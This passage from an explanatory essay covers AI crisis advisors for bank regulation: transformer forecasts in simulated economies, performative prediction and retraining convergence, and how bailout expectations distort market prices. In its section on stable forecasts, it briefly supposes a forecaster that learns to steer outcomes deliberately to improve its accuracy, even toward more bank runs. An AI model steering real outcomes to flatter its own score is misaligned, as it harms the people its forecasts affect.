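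A crisis advisor needs to predict the size of a policy's effect as well as its direction. In the running example, a capital requirement that costs 2% of a year's income is worth adopting because it saves 3%. An advisor that forecast a fall in risk from 40% to only 30% would get the direction right but estimate the saving at 1% and recommend against the policy.

Readers, including Olivier Wang and Nathaniel Bechhofer, objected to the experiment. The transformer had received the parameters and the shocks, which nobody knows for a real economy. The simulated economy was also linear, so a linear model should already have fitted it well, leaving little room for improvement.

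Gupta and Imas responded with a second experiment in which the transformer received only the observable variables. They compared the transformer with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates a system's hidden state and updates the estimate as new data arrive. The transformer had a substantially lower mean squared error.

This answers the complaint about privileged information, but the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. In a linear economy with normally distributed shocks, no method can beat a Kalman filter that has the correct equations and parameters. If the shocks were normal, the filter must have had the wrong equations or parameters, and the transformer may have won by working out from recent data what kind of economy it was in. That would be useful, but it requires some observations under the new rule, and a regulator wants the forecast before adopting the rule. A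 lower forecast error also doesn't show that the transformer would trace the effects of a policy change any better than in the original experiment.

### Training on rules that history never tried

A larger test followed in July 2026, when *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) introduced DSGE-Gym, a set of simulated economies for testing whether a model's predictions hold up in unfamiliar conditions. DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, the family of structural models that includes the New Keynesian model. The paper reports results for eight economies, from one with 11 variables to a European Central Bank model with 230.

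The task is to predict the economy's next state from its current state and the shocks about to hit it. Because the shocks are part of the input, chance plays almost no role in the outcome, and any error shows that the network has not learned how the economy works. Xu trained five methods, from a linear model to a transformer, on data from ordinary times under one policy rule, then tested them under shocks five times the normal size and, separately, under a changed rule.

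In ordinary conditions, the errors were at most about 0.08 standard deviations of the variables. Under the extreme shocks, they rose to as much as 40 times that level, and the most flexible networks did worst. The transformer's error in the simplest economy was 3.8.

Xu then trained the same methods on the same amount of simulated data, but with large shocks and varied policy rules. The table shows the transformer's errors after the policy rule changes.

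| Simulated economy and change of rule | Error after training on the old rule only | Error after training on many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy: higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Economy with job search: more generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Economy with new firms: lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| New Keynesian: interest rates react more to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
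| Two countries: interest rates also react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| European Central Bank model: interest rates react more to inflation | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The wider training helped most in the first three economies, where the new rule moved the economy into conditions that the old data did not cover. Xu reports that in such cases it cut errors by a factor of 10 to 280 across the five methods, and by a factor of about 670 for the linear model in the economy with new firms. In the last three economies, the new rule mostly kept conditions within the range of the old data, so errors were small even without the wider training, which helped little or increased them.

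A capital rule might make booms milder, which would keep the economy in familiar conditions, but it could also permanently change how much capital banks hold and how much they lend. DSGE-Gym includes a model with banks, but Xu reports no results for it.

The transformer still had large errors under extreme shocks. The wider training reduced its error in the basic economy from 3.8 to 1.5 but raised it in the economy with new firms from 3.9 to 5.2. A linear approximation to the basic economy's true equations also did poorly under extreme shocks, with an error of about 0.80, roughly twice that of a simple neural network. This is another reason to doubt that methods built on linear effects will work for crises.

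The large improvements also call for caution, because the rules in the test lay within the range covered by the wider training data, so the networks were interpolating between familiar rules. Xu acknowledges this and lists two tests still to run. One would withhold a whole range of rules from training. The other would generate varied training data without economic theory, to find out whether the theory helps or variety alone is enough.

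### When the simulator is wrong

Gupta and Imas and Xu all tested their networks on the same simulated economies that had produced the training data. Their results therefore show how well a network can learn a simulator, but not whether the simulator matches the real economy. Suppose the risk of a crisis is 40%, and a new rule makes banks hold 3 more percentage points of capital. The simulator assumes that each point of capital removes 10 points of risk, but real banks respond to the rule by making riskier loans, so each point removes only 6. A network that learned the simulator perfectly would forecast a 10% risk, while the true risk would be 22%. Training it on more booms from the same simulator would reinforce the error.

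Xu warns that simulated data can be "confidently wrong" in this way, and that the danger is greatest where no real data exist to check them. Gupta and Imas point out that economists who use structural models directly face the same problem. They are right, so a network trained on simulations is still subject to the Lucas critique, because it relies on the simulator's assumptions about how people respond to new rules. The basic New Keynesian model, for example, has no banks, so a network trained on it could learn nothing about bank runs.

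An advisor could train on several simulators with different assumptions about how banks adapt. If one led to a forecast of 10% and another to 22%, regulators would at least know that the forecast depended on those assumptions. They would still need real evidence to choose between them.

In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025) fitted a structural model to US data from 1947 to 1959 and used it to simulate ten million quarters. They trained small transformers on a mixture of 90% simulated data and 10% real data from 1960 to 2017. In forecasts for late 2017 to mid-2025, a period that includes the pandemic and the inflation that followed, the transformers matched or beat a standard statistical model at predicting the range in which each of seven variables would fall. Reducing the weight on the simulated data made the forecasts worse overall.

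This is good evidence that economic theory can help a network when real data are scarce. It does not test the Lucas critique, because Chib and colleagues did not have the transformers predict the effects of a change in rules. As Lucas warned, a model can make good short-term forecasts and still be wrong about a policy nobody has tried. The seven variables also leave out credit and bank capital.

### What a test on real data would need

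A proper test would start with a real rule change that regulators made for reasons unrelated to current risks. Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues' method of sorting policy actions by motive would help find suitable cases. Researchers would freeze the model before the announcement, using only earlier data, and publish its forecasts under both the old and new rules.

They would also need to measure more than crises, which are too rare to provide an answer within a few decades. Data on bank-level outcomes, such as lending, capital and the riskiness of new loans, would provide one much sooner and help separate the two effects of a rule. If banks held more capital and made the same kinds of loans as before, the rule would be offsetting risk without changing that part of their behaviour. If their new loans became riskier, the old coefficients would no longer apply.

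Some banks would have to remain outside the new rule for comparison. If the rule applied only above a certain size, researchers could compare banks just above and below the cutoff, although this would miss effects on the system as a whole, such as fire sales. Researchers should also compare the network's forecasts with those of a simple linear model and of the structural model that generated its training data. If the network could not beat the structural model, training it on simulations would have added nothing to what economists could calculate directly.

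A model might predict the response to one rule change by luck, so the test would have to cover many. The number of changes matters more than the number of banks or quarters observed after each one. Countries often adopt international banking standards at about the same time, so even a study of 40 countries might contain only a handful of independent changes. Retraining the advisor after each change would give it more to learn from, but too late to help regulators decide whether to make that change.

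## Whether retraining restores accuracy

When a model's forecasts stop matching events, developers usually retrain it on newer data. For a crisis advisor, those data include the effects of its own warnings. In an earlier example, one round of retraining cut the estimated risk in the red zone from 40% to 10%, and governments stopped acting on a danger that was still there. Further rounds might correct that mistake or keep repeating it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

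### How a model changes its own data

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that appear once people use that model. The model's performative error is its average error on those data:

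PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty, for the model's error on case z. Changing θ affects the result in two ways, because it changes both the forecasts and the events.

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model better fits D(θ), the data that using θ produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative error, which is a model's error on the data its own use would produce.

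In the running example, the model can be a single number p, the risk that the advisor announces for every red-zone country. Retraining replaces p with the observed frequency of crises, which is R(p) if there are enough episodes. A stable model is then the same as a self-consistent forecast.

### When retraining converges

The outcome of retraining depends on how strongly the data react to the forecasts. The map D is ε-sensitive if a change in θ moves the distribution of the data by at most ε times as much. With the response R(p) = 0.40 − 0.5p, raising the forecast by ten percentage points lowers the risk by five, so ε is 0.5.

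Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The number γ measures the loss's strong convexity, meaning how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best fit. The number β measures its smoothness, meaning how much a change in the data can change its slope. For squared error, both are 2, so the sensitivity has to be below 1.

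The proof compares two models a distance s apart. The data they produce differ by at most εs, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεs. The slope rises at a rate of at least γ on either side of the best fit, so the best fits to the two datasets are at most (εβ/γ)s apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting model.

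With the response 0.40 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast, an advisor that begins at 40% is 13.3 percentage points above the stable forecast of 26.7%. Each round of retraining halves the gap, so it falls below one point after four rounds.

Under the stronger response, 0.40 − 1.5p, the forecasts never settled, even though the risk could not fall below 10%. The swings are wider if regulators can remove the risk entirely. An announcement of 40% then leads to no crises, so the retrained advisor announces 0%. Regulators relax, the risk returns to 40%, and the forecasts alternate between 40% and 0% forever, each wrong by 40 points. Starting near the self-consistent forecast of 16% does not help, because each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.5. An advisor that began at 15% would reach 0% after eight rounds and then join the same cycle.

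A stronger policy response can therefore make retraining fail. This is a problem because a crisis advisor depends on regulators who listen closely and act effectively. When retraining makes the advisor's forecasts swing, there are an average of 20 crises per hundred episodes, compared with 16 under the self-consistent forecast. If its developers had never retrained it, the advisor would have kept announcing 40%, and there would have been no crises.

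Thresholds are worse still, because a tiny change in the forecast can move the risk by a large amount, so no finite sensitivity describes the response. With the earlier threshold of 25%, the retrained forecasts alternate between 40% and 10%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that such jumps occur in practice. In Wisconsin public schools, students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted score that determines who receives extra help.

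### Ways to stop the swings

One remedy is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest round. Farina and Perdomo proved that if an advisor does this and then picks at random among the models it has produced, the mixture is stable on average, however people respond. The table shows the retrained forecasts when every round has the same number of episodes.

| Forecast | Response 0.40 − 0.5p, latest data | Response 0.40 − 1.5p, latest data | Response 0.40 − 1.5p, all past data |
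|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Fourth | 25% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Fifth | 27.5% | 40% | 16.25% |
| Eventually | 26.7% | Swings between 0% and 40% | 16% |

Pooling the data works here because each new round changes the average less than the last. When officials act at a threshold, pooling produces forecasts that cluster around 25%, like those of the hovering advisor described earlier, and about 25 crises per hundred episodes instead of 10.

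Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the sensitivity exceeds the limit, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists think have no fast general solution. This matters little for one national figure, which an advisor could find by trial and error, but it does matter for a model with thousands of parameters.

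*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a shortcut for cases where the risk responds linearly to the forecast. Two rounds of retraining give three forecasts, which are enough to calculate the whole response. Suppose the forecasts are 40%, 20% and 30%. Lowering the forecast from 40% to 20% raised the risk from 20% to 30%, so the slope is −0.5. The risk at a forecast of zero must then be 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%, and the advisor can move directly to the stable forecast of 40%/1.5, or 26.7%, without further retraining.

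Hardt's shortcut also works for strong responses, as long as they stay linear. Under the response 0.40 − 1.5p, an advisor that started with a forecast of 15% would next obtain 17.5% and then 13.75%, and could correctly calculate the stable forecast of 16%. An advisor that started at 40% would get the wrong answer because the risk cannot fall below zero. It would obtain 0% and then 40%, infer a slope of −1 instead of −1.5, and forecast 20%, at which the actual risk is 10%.

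Hardt also shows that penalizing large forecasts can make retraining converge. With a penalty equal to the squared forecast, each retrained forecast under the stronger response is half the observed risk. The forecasts then settle at 11.4%, half the actual risk of 22.9%, and someone who knows the slope has to convert that figure back to 16%.

### What a stable forecast is worth

Even when retraining converges, the stable forecast may not be the most accurate. In the running example, announcing the stable forecast of 26.7% gives an expected squared error of 0.196. Announcing 32.5% lowers the risk to 23.75% and gives an error of 0.189, the lowest possible. The higher forecast overstates the risk by almost nine points, but it makes crises rarer and so easier to predict.

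Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by splitting performative error into two parts. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of a new model θ on the data that the current model φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures learning, or how well the new model fits the world as it is. The bracket measures steering, or how much the error changes because the new model affects the world. Raising the forecast from 26.7% to 32.5% increases the first term from 0.196 to 0.199 because the higher forecast fits current data less well, but steering reduces the error by 0.010. Retraining never produces this improvement because it minimises only the first term.

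Here, steering for accuracy also prevents about three crises in a hundred, but only by luck. Suppose the forecast concerns bank runs, and frightened depositors make the risk 0.10 + 0.80p. The sensitivity is 0.8, so the theorem applies, and retraining moves the forecast from 40% to 42%, then 43.6%, and eventually to 50%. Half the banks then suffer runs, as forecast, but the squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast in this example. Announcing either 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.10, with 10 runs per hundred banks in the first case and 90 in the second.

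Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved more generally, in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, that the only stable model may be the one with the greatest performative error, even when retraining is sure to converge. In their construction, this happens when the sensitivity is between half the limit and the limit, as it is here at 0.8.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models must lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The two are therefore close when the sensitivity, ε, is tiny. In the running example, L is 1, so the bound is 50 percentage points, but the actual gap is about six.

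Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they generate are always consistent with them, as with the hovering advisor. To find a better forecast, developers would have to announce different figures on purpose and watch what followed. An online platform can do this with its recommendations, but a central bank that did so would be publishing risk estimates it did not believe. Accuracy alone would also give the bank no reason to prefer 10 runs to 90, which matters more if the forecaster can learn to steer outcomes deliberately.

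### Sixty years for one round

So far, each round of retraining has measured the risk perfectly. With n independent episodes, the standard error of an estimated risk r is √(r(1 − r)/n). Estimating 26.7% with a standard error of five points therefore takes

n = 0.267 × 0.733 / 0.05² ≈ 78

red-zone episodes. The historical record contains roughly 90 in 67 years, so one round would take almost sixty years. The four rounds that bring the forecast within a point of its stable value would take more than two centuries. And even five points is a wide margin. It means that an advisor whose true figure was 26.7% could easily report 20% or 33%.

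Hardt's shortcut needs only two rounds. If each round has a standard error of about five points, the shortcut would locate the stable forecast to within roughly three points. But the two rounds would still need about 150 episodes, or more than a century of data.

Errors also carry over from one round to the next. If the advisor overestimates the risk by chance, regulators do more, and the next round's data come from a safer world. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to include this inherited uncertainty in a confidence interval. With a slope of −0.5, a standard error of five points per round grows to √(5²/(1 − 0.5²)), or about 5.8. With a slope of −0.9, it grows to 11.5, and a 95% confidence interval that ignored the inherited error would contain the stable forecast only about 61% of the time.

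Gao and colleagues' method seems to suit crises in that it was designed for policies that governments can change only a few times, but its guarantees rely on many observations in every round. The method can give an advisor a more accurate measure of how little it knows, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of crisis episodes.

A model with many variables needs even more data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on samples comes close to a stable model if the sensitivity is below half the earlier limit. The running example's 0.5 just misses this condition. The sample size their proof requires grows as 1/(εδ)^m, where ε is the sensitivity, δ is the tolerated error and m is the number of variables, including the outcome. With ten indicators and one outcome, halving the tolerated error multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. The proof gives a worst-case guarantee,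 and later methods do much better.

Some of those methods reduce the data needed, and others reduce the number of times a developer has to release a new model. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the number of releases grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, but the number of observations still grows at least in proportion to that accuracy. The paper's motivating example is a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can update its model only a few dozen times a year. A crisis advisor, by contrast, can easily announce a new figure but has few crises to learn from, and no release schedule can produce more.

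An advisor could instead update after every episode, which makes better use of scarce data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method of this kind that converges when the sensitivity is below the original limit. Pooled retraining can also update after every episode, and its guarantee holds for any response. After T episodes, its average squared error is at most (1 + ln T)/T higher than that of the best fixed forecast. For 90 episodes that is about 0.06, the same penalty as being wrong by 25 percentage points every time. This is an upper bound, so the advisor might do far better in practice.

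### An economy that remembers

The basic theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, no matter when people use it. But earlier warnings can have lasting effects. Banks that raised capital after the last warning may still have it, and a depositor who lost money in a run may be quicker to withdraw next time.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) show in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* that retraining can fail where it would otherwise succeed if the data depend on the previous state of the world as well as on the current model. Suppose that depositors stay nervous, so that the risk of a run is 2%, plus 0.6 times the previous risk, plus 0.6 times the forecast. Retraining would converge if the previous risk had no effect. Because it does, forecasts that start at 10% climb to 14%, 19% and 25%, and keep rising until a run is certain. For squared error, this kind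 of dependence on the past lowers the tolerable sensitivity to the forecast from 1 to 0.5.

Slow adjustment by banks can also help, because it damps the overreaction. Suppose each round's risk is halfway between the previous risk and the regulators' target of 0.40 − 1.5p. The forecasts then run 40%, 20%, 15% and 16.25%, and settle at 16%, whereas they would swing forever if banks adjusted immediately. Whether an advisor could safely retrain therefore depends on how quickly banks and depositors react, and nobody can estimate that speed from a handful of crises.

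Brown and colleagues also study a method in which developers wait to retrain the model until the world has stopped changing in response to it. This method requires less retraining but more rounds of observation, and for crises, observations are the scarcer of the two.

The economy also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the advisor. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data as a mixture:

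D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

The part P_t changes over time regardless of the model, and α_t is its share in round t. A large outside share weakens the feedback, which makes swings less likely. If half the risk came from outside causes, a slope of −1.5 would become −0.75, and retraining would converge if those causes stayed the same. Retraining can track slow changes in them, but Lee and Zrnic find that it is ineffective when they change unpredictably. Over the sixty years of a single round, new kinds of lender, new rules and new ways to withdraw money could appear, so the advisor would have measured an economy that no longer existed. Hardt's shortcut would fail too, because it could not separate changes in the world from responses to the forecast.

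The guarantee for Farina and Perdomo's pooled method holds under any kind of memory or outside change. It is the most general result so far, but it compares the advisor only with the best fixed forecast in hindsight. If the risk was 40% for the first half of the record and 10% for the second, that forecast would be 25%. An advisor that announced 25% throughout would meet the guarantee and be wrong by 15 points in every episode.

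These extensions answer many of the mathematical objections to retraining, but none makes it practical for forecasting national crises. Retraining is more promising for events that happen often. An advisor could forecast how much each bank will lend next quarter, or how many deposits it will lose in a week, and thousands of outcomes a year would show whether those forecasts still held after regulators began to use them. Retraining could keep these bank forecasts accurate, but the advisor would still have to rely on theory and a few dozen episodes to estimate how likely a national crisis is when banks weaken.

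## When market prices already reflect the expected rescue

Retraining updates the link between an advisor's inputs and its forecasts, but it cannot restore information that the inputs no longer contain. Many models of bank distress rely on market prices. A low share price suggests that investors doubt a bank's prospects. Bond spreads, the extra interest a bank pays compared with a safe borrower, rise when investors expect losses. So does the price of credit default swaps, which insure against the bank's default.

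All these prices also depend on what investors expect the authorities to do. In one week of July 2008, shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae nearly doubled, from $7.07 to $14.13, on hopes of a government rescue, according to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton. A model using only the share price would have classified the rise as a recovery.

The running example has the same problem. Suppose a contract pays £100 if a country has a financial crisis within three years, with no interest or extra charge for bearing risk. In a red-zone country whose government is sure to act, the risk is 10%, so the contract costs £10. It also costs £10 in a country where the risk is 10% without any action. An advisor that used the contract price as its no-action forecast would report 10% for both countries, suggesting little need to act in either. If the red-zone government therefore did not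 act, its risk would return to 40%.

### Two banks with the same share price

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, worked out when a regulator can still learn from such prices. In their model, traders collectively know a bank's condition, meaning the cash it can expect to generate if nobody intervenes. The regulator sees the share price and has its own estimate of the bank's condition, which may be wrong by up to κ in either direction. Traders set the price first, and the regulator then decides whether to intervene. Intervening has a cost for the regulator, so it wants to rescue only banks whose condition is below some cutoff. The share price is

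price = value without a rescue + chance of a rescue × gain from a rescue

In equilibrium, traders are right about the chance of a rescue, and the regulator makes its best decision given the price and its own estimate.

Suppose the regulator wants to rescue any bank worth less than £6 a share, and a rescue adds £3 a share. The table shows the prices of four banks if traders expect the regulator to rescue exactly those banks.

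| Value without a rescue | Regulator's preferred decision | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| £4 | Rescue | £7 |
| £5 | Rescue | £8 |
| £7 | Do nothing | £7 |
| £8 | Do nothing | £8 |

A price of £7 could belong to a failing bank that traders expect the regulator to save or to a sound bank that needs no help. Every price between £6 and £9 is ambiguous in this way, and without a rescue the failing bank would always be worth £3 less than the sound one.

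The ambiguity arises only if intervention raises the price of the security. If the regulator instead closes weak banks and sells their assets cheaply, intervention hurts shareholders. The price then always falls as a bank's condition worsens, so the regulator can work out the bank's condition from the price alone.

### How much the regulator needs to know

If the regulator's own estimate is never wrong by more than £1, it can tell the two £7 banks apart. Its estimate will be between £3 and £5 for the weak bank and between £6 and £8 for the sound one. If the error can reach £2, the ranges become £2 to £6 and £5 to £9, and an estimate of £5.50 fits both. Since banks with the same price differ by the gain from a rescue, T, the regulator can always make its preferred decision only if

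κ < T/2

which is £1.50 here. The price narrows the possibilities to two banks, and the regulator's estimate picks one of them. Market prices are therefore a poor substitute for inspecting banks, even in a model where traders know everything.

If the error can exceed £1.50, the example has no equilibrium. This is easiest to see when the regulator has no estimate of its own. If two banks had the same price, the regulator would have to treat them alike, but then the stronger one would be worth more and their prices would differ. If every bank had a different price, the regulator could work out each bank's condition from its price and would rescue exactly those below £6. But that would give the £4 bank and the £7 bank the same price.

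Bond and colleagues interpret the missing equilibrium as a breakdown of trading, with dealers no longer quoting prices for some banks because they would lose money. A trader who knows the £4 bank needs a rescue might pay almost £7 for its shares. If the regulator takes that price as a sign of health and does nothing, the trader is left with shares worth £4. Siemroth (2019), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, gives a general condition for prices to reveal what traders know, and finds that it can fail when revealing this information leads to a policy response that hurts them.

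When the regulator's error is only slightly below the limit, its preferred outcome is possible, but so are worse ones. Bond and colleagues show that the regulator may then rescue too many banks if it relies on share prices, and too few if it relies on debt prices. Using both kinds of price removes the worse outcomes, but it doesn't help a regulator whose own information is too poor.

A prediction market would help even that regulator. Traders would buy and sell a contract that pays £1 if the regulator rescues the bank. The contract would cost £1 for the weak bank and nothing for the sound one, so the regulator could subtract the value of the expected rescue from the share price. This works only if outsiders can verify that a rescue happened, which is easier for a public bailout than for quiet pressure on a bank's managers.

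The regulator could also commit in advance to a rule that depends only on the price. An equilibrium would then exist, but banks in different conditions would need different prices, so the chance of a rescue could fall only gradually as banks got stronger. With a gain of £3 from a rescue, the chance must fall by less than a third for each extra £1 of a bank's value, or the price would stop rising. The chance therefore falls from certainty to zero over a range of at least £3 in value, and within that range the regulator saves some banks it would rather leave alone or abandons some it would rather save.

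The precise limit of half the gain depends on traders knowing the bank's condition exactly. When Bond and colleagues let both the traders and the regulator be uncertain, they could prove only that no equilibrium exists if the regulator has no information of its own, and that one does exist if both are fairly well informed.

### Inflation forecasts that never move

Central banks face a similar problem if they base policy on other people's forecasts. Some economists had proposed that a central bank set interest rates so that private forecasts of inflation matched its target. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) showed that a strict version of this policy typically has no equilibrium in which forecasters correctly anticipate what the central bank will do.

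If the policy worked, private inflation forecasts would always be 2%, say, whatever was happening to the economy, so they would no longer contain the information the policy relied on. A central bank that reacted only to those forecasts would see the same figure in a calm year as after a jump in oil prices, and would set the same interest rate. But forecasters who knew about the oil prices would then expect higher inflation, so their forecasts could not stay at 2%.

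A looser rule leaves some information in the forecasts, but perhaps very little. In a simplified case, a shock adds one percentage point to inflation, each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by one point, and the central bank raises the rate by nine times the gap between private forecasts and its 2% target. Forecasters who understand the rule will predict 2.1% inflation, so the bank will raise the rate by 0.9 points. An unexpected error of 0.1 points in measuring their forecasts would double that rise or cancel it. Bernanke and Woodford found that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties, and that broader rules based on forecasts are prone to multiple equilibria.

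Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit structural model. According to Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, they thought such a bank could and should still keep private forecasts on target, but as a result of its policy and not as the rule for setting it. Woolsey objects that they assume all forecasters share one true model of the economy. Nobody has that model in practice, so he thinks the central bank should also adjust its policy when private forecasters disagree with the bank. His objection is reasonable because a structural model can also be wrong, but it supports combining the model with private forecasts rather than relying on private forecasts alone.

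### Why traders may trade less

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott assume that the price already contains everything traders know. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, ask how that knowledge gets into the price, and find that government policy can discourage traders from putting it there. They explain the mechanism in a working-paper version, Bond and Goldstein (2011). Each trader has a little information about a bank and dislikes risk. The number of shares a trader buys is

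expected gain per share / (dislike of risk × variance of the gain)

Suppose a trader expects to gain £1 a share, with a variance of 4. Now suppose the regulator has its own information and uses it to help banks that are weaker than their price suggests, while taking something from those that are stronger. If this offsets a quarter of every surprise, the expected gain falls to £0.75, but the variance falls further, to 4 × 0.75² = 2.25. The trader therefore buys a third more shares, and the price reflects more of what the trader knows. (Errors in the regulator's information would add back some of the risk.)

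A regulator that only follows the price provides no such protection, because traders can already tell from the price what the regulator will do. They trade less on what they know, so the price becomes less informative. Bond and Goldstein conclude that a government planning moderate help for weak banks should commit to using prices somewhat less than would seem best once it sees them. They suggest that an official who is overconfident in the government's own information could achieve this. Better government information also improves decisions directly and makes prices more informative.

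In this model, announcing the government's policy goal makes traders less uncertain, so they trade more, but publishing what the government knows about a bank's condition takes away their advantage, so they trade less. In Bond, Goldstein and Prescott's model, publishing the regulator's estimate helps, because traders already know the bank's condition and are unsure only of what the regulator will do. But Bond, Goldstein and Prescott warn that banks may give less access to a regulator that publishes what it finds. An advisor that published a risk score for every bank could therefore get less information from both market prices and the banks themselves. Publishing the rule for acting on the scores would be safer.

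These conclusions apply to policies that help weak banks. If the government closes weak banks instead, Bond and Goldstein find that relying more on prices has the opposite effect and makes traders trade more on what they know.

### Evidence from bank bonds

Bailouts usually protect a bank's lenders rather than its shareholders, so an expected rescue should distort bond prices most. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (Hett and Schmidt, 2013) shows that the response of debt prices relative to share prices is proportional to the chance that lenders will bear the loss. If investors put the chance of a bailout at 75%, this response is a quarter of its normal size.

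In a test using 2008 data on large US financial institutions, the link between an institution's risk and the relative movements of its debt and shares weakened after the government-backed rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March. It almost disappeared after the failure of Lehman Brothers in September and the bailouts that followed. Other kinds of company showed no comparable change, which makes general market turmoil a less likely explanation.

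*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) found a similar pattern in US bonds over a longer period, 1990 to 2020. Until 2011, the spreads of the largest financial firms responded less to risk than those of smaller financial firms or of large companies in other industries. After 2012 there was no such difference. By then the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had given regulators new powers to impose losses on lenders to failing institutions.

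The most direct evidence on forecasting comes from *Equity and Bond Market Signals as Leading Indicators of Bank Fragility* (Gropp, Vesala and Vulpes, 2006). The paper compares bond spreads at European Union banks with the "distance to default", which uses share prices to estimate how far the value of a bank's assets is above the level at which it would default. The distance to default gave warnings 6 to 18 months ahead, while spreads were informative only shortly before trouble. An implicit government safety net made spreads less predictive.

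These studies show that expected rescues make bond prices less informative, but they don't show that regulators' reliance on prices has the same effect. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott cite one result that comes closer to their model. The debt of weaker US banks rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination results. Bad news about a bank can evidently raise the price of its debt if investors expect supervisors to step in.

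### What a more capable model could recover

Over one year, a bond spread is roughly

chance of default × chance of no bailout × share of the debt lost

If lenders would lose half their money without a bailout, a bank with a 4% chance of default and a 75% chance of a bailout if it defaults has a spread of 0.5%. A bank with a 1% chance of default and no chance of a bailout has the same spread. No model, however capable, can use spreads alone to tell these banks apart.

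A model with more data might do better. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, estimates the chance of default from options on a bank's shares, then compares it with the price of insuring the bank's debt. The method relies on his assumption that a default wipes out shareholders even when the government repays lenders. In the example, the options would imply default risks of 4% and 1%. But regulators also give banks emergency loans or guarantees before they default, which supports share prices as well. An advisor that gave early warnings would encourage this help, making share prices harder to interpret too.

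Falasconi also argues that data alone cannot show why spreads have changed. When investors think a bailout less likely, borrowing becomes more expensive, so banks borrow less and their chance of default falls. He therefore uses a structural model of how banks respond. He estimates that after 2010, lower expectations of a bailout added 28 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to spreads, weaker fundamentals added 18, and tighter regulation subtracted 12, for a total rise of 34. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about banks, so a more capable AI using the same method would have the same weakness as the simulated economies discussed earlier.

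The size of the distortion also changes over time. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) finds that the largest US banks paid about 170% more to borrow from investors after the 2008 crisis than before it, at the same risk of insolvency, because investors thought a bailout less likely. A model trained on earlier data to infer risk from spreads would have greatly overstated the danger. The published version of Hett and Schmidt's work, *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (2017), finds instead that expectations of a bailout peaked after Lehman's failure and then only returned to their pre-crisis level. Both findings imply that the same spread has corresponded to different risks of insolvency at different times.

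News and analysts' reports, like prices, may already reflect an expected rescue. A cheerful article about a bank may reflect its rising share price, or a rumour that the government will support it. A language model could estimate the odds of a rescue from articles that explicitly discuss one, but traders read the same articles. Nobody can check the estimate for a bank that never gets into trouble.

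An expected rescue distorts supervisory records less than it distorts market prices. Missed loan payments, cash reserves and the dates on which a bank must repay its own lenders describe its condition before any rescue. Expecting a rescue may tempt the bank to make riskier loans, but complete records would show those loans. The records can still be distorted because banks record many of their bonds at market prices and may move loans off their books, and because investors may change their holdings in response to the model. Even so, a more capable model would help most with analysing these records. In the share-price example, a model that used them to cut the regulator's maximum error from £2 to £1 would make the market price informative again.

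Standard training would not limit the advisor's reliance on prices as Bond and Goldstein recommend. A model trained to minimise forecast errors gives prices whatever weight best fits the existing data, regardless of how that weight will later affect traders. To keep prices informative, its developers would have to set the weight lower and accept somewhat less accurate forecasts at first.

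## What the advisor is rewarded for

Standard training rewards an advisor only for accuracy, but the policymaker wants fewer crises at an acceptable cost. The two aims are compatible as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

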